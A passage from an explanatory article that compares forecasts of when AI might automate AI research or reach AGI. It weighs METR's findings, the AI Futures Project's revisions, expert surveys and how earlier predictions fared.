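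thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is possible but less than 50 per cent likely. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among people who worry most about such risks, the consensus is that the extreme ones are more likely a few years away than a few months. It also describes these people as a small circle, so their forecasts may agree partly because they share assumptions.

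### Why the answers lie so far apart

Much of the gap between the 2027 and 2050 forecasts comes from their definitions. A superhuman AI researcher has to replace the staff of one kind of company, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to excel in every mainly non-physical occupation, be on sale at a reasonable price, and convince a majority of the panel. The two forecasts are compatible, so the successor claim could be true decades before anyone builds a machine that the panel would call general.

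Tadepalli (2026), who had earlier written an explainer largely endorsing METR's findings, says in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the real disagreement is about what happens after AI research is automated. METR's report measures progress towards that automation and contains no evidence about the next step. According to Tadepalli, people who expect general superintelligence much later usually think this step will be slow, because AI will need data from fields outside AI research. An automated researcher could run thousands of training experiments a day, but it would need at least five years to learn how hospital patients fare over five years, unless somebody had already kept the records.

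The samples also differ. Most of AAAI's respondents were academics, and the institute's experts include economists and policy researchers. Company researchers have the advantage of seeing unreleased models, but they may also have joined their companies because they already expected fast progress. The AI Futures Project's authors work full-time on scenarios of this kind.

The dates of these forecasts matter because even a well-informed opinion from the spring may be out of date. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher was about 2030 until METR's report led him to move it to 2027. The institute's panel answered six months before that report, and the AAAI survey came out twenty months before the AI Futures update. Thomas Kwa's simplified model, which METR published in February 2026, put 99 per cent automation of AI research at about 2032.

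People who have seen the same evidence still disagree about whether training can give AI the judgement needed for research, often called "research taste". Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI has recently become very good at. He thinks much of the progress in both comes from working very persistently on problems that nobody has got round to solving.

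The comparison works well for small experiments, which return a score within hours, but less well for decisions about the largest training runs. A program can check a formal proof in seconds, so a model can practise on a million of them. If testing an idea at full scale takes a month and a whole data centre, a model gets only twelve results a year. Small experiments can replace large ones only to the extent that their results carry over, and Anthropic's agents have already found a method that did not carry over cleanly.

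Lifland and colleagues assume that research judgement improves along with AI's other abilities. In the typical run that matches METR's estimate, AI reaches the level of a median human researcher by September 2026. The two rejected papers suggest that this projection is too high for open questions, although the agents that wrote them ran on older models. TasteVal's results fit the projection better, but its models could usually see a score after each experiment. A good test would ask models and researchers to predict which of a company's ideas will still work at full scale, before anyone has tried them.

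### How earlier forecasts have fared

Todd compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also expected it to be slower than it was, as did Todd, although critics had accused him of believing company hype. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found it a good rule of thumb that what they promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

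The institute's spring survey is an example of how quickly such forecasts can become outdated. Panelists predicted the length of the longest software tasks that any model would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take people. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Experts had also expected models to reach eight hours in about 2030, but eight hours is less than one and a half doublings above the Mythos result.

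Panelists have slightly raised their expectations. On a ten-level scale of AI's likely impact on society by 2040, experts who answered both times moved from an average of 7.86 in mid-2025 to 8.06 nine months later, and superforecasters moved from 7.50 to 7.89. In a tournament that closed in October 2022, superforecasters put the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050 at 20.5 per cent. The latest forecasts imply a figure of about 40 per cent, though the question was different.

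This record is a reason to expect somewhat earlier dates than the panel gives, but not a strong reason to replace 2050 with 2027, because 18 months of benchmark scores cannot test a forecast about every office job in the economy. Performance in real work has also fallen short of some of the fastest forecasts. Naam finds that between June and October, the length of tasks AI could reliably do inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted.

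The AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the group's scenario, a figure the group later raised to about 75 per cent. AI's speed-up of AI research was further behind, at about 17 per cent of what the scenario predicted. Yet by November the group thought that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

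The AI Futures Project has revised its forecast dates several times. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made only slight changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and conceded that their original method had "huge weaknesses" because nobody knows how long a task AI must handle before it can replace programmers. The large revision in November came less than three months later.

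The group deserves credit for grading itself in public and changing its mind. But a forecast date that can move by three years because of one report, much of it redacted, is very uncertain. METR's staff had not expected much acceleration either, according to thezvi, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Kokotajlo's record predates the group's and includes a 2021 forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, judges that its technical predictions held up, including that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, and that 2026 would be the age of the AI assistant, but that most of its predictions about politics and culture did not. The 2027 forecast is conditional on there being no deliberate slowdown. A slowdown would be a political event, and his record is weakest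 on questions of that kind. If companies or governments do slow AI development, 2027 could pass without a superhuman AI researcher, and that would not show whether the forecast was right.
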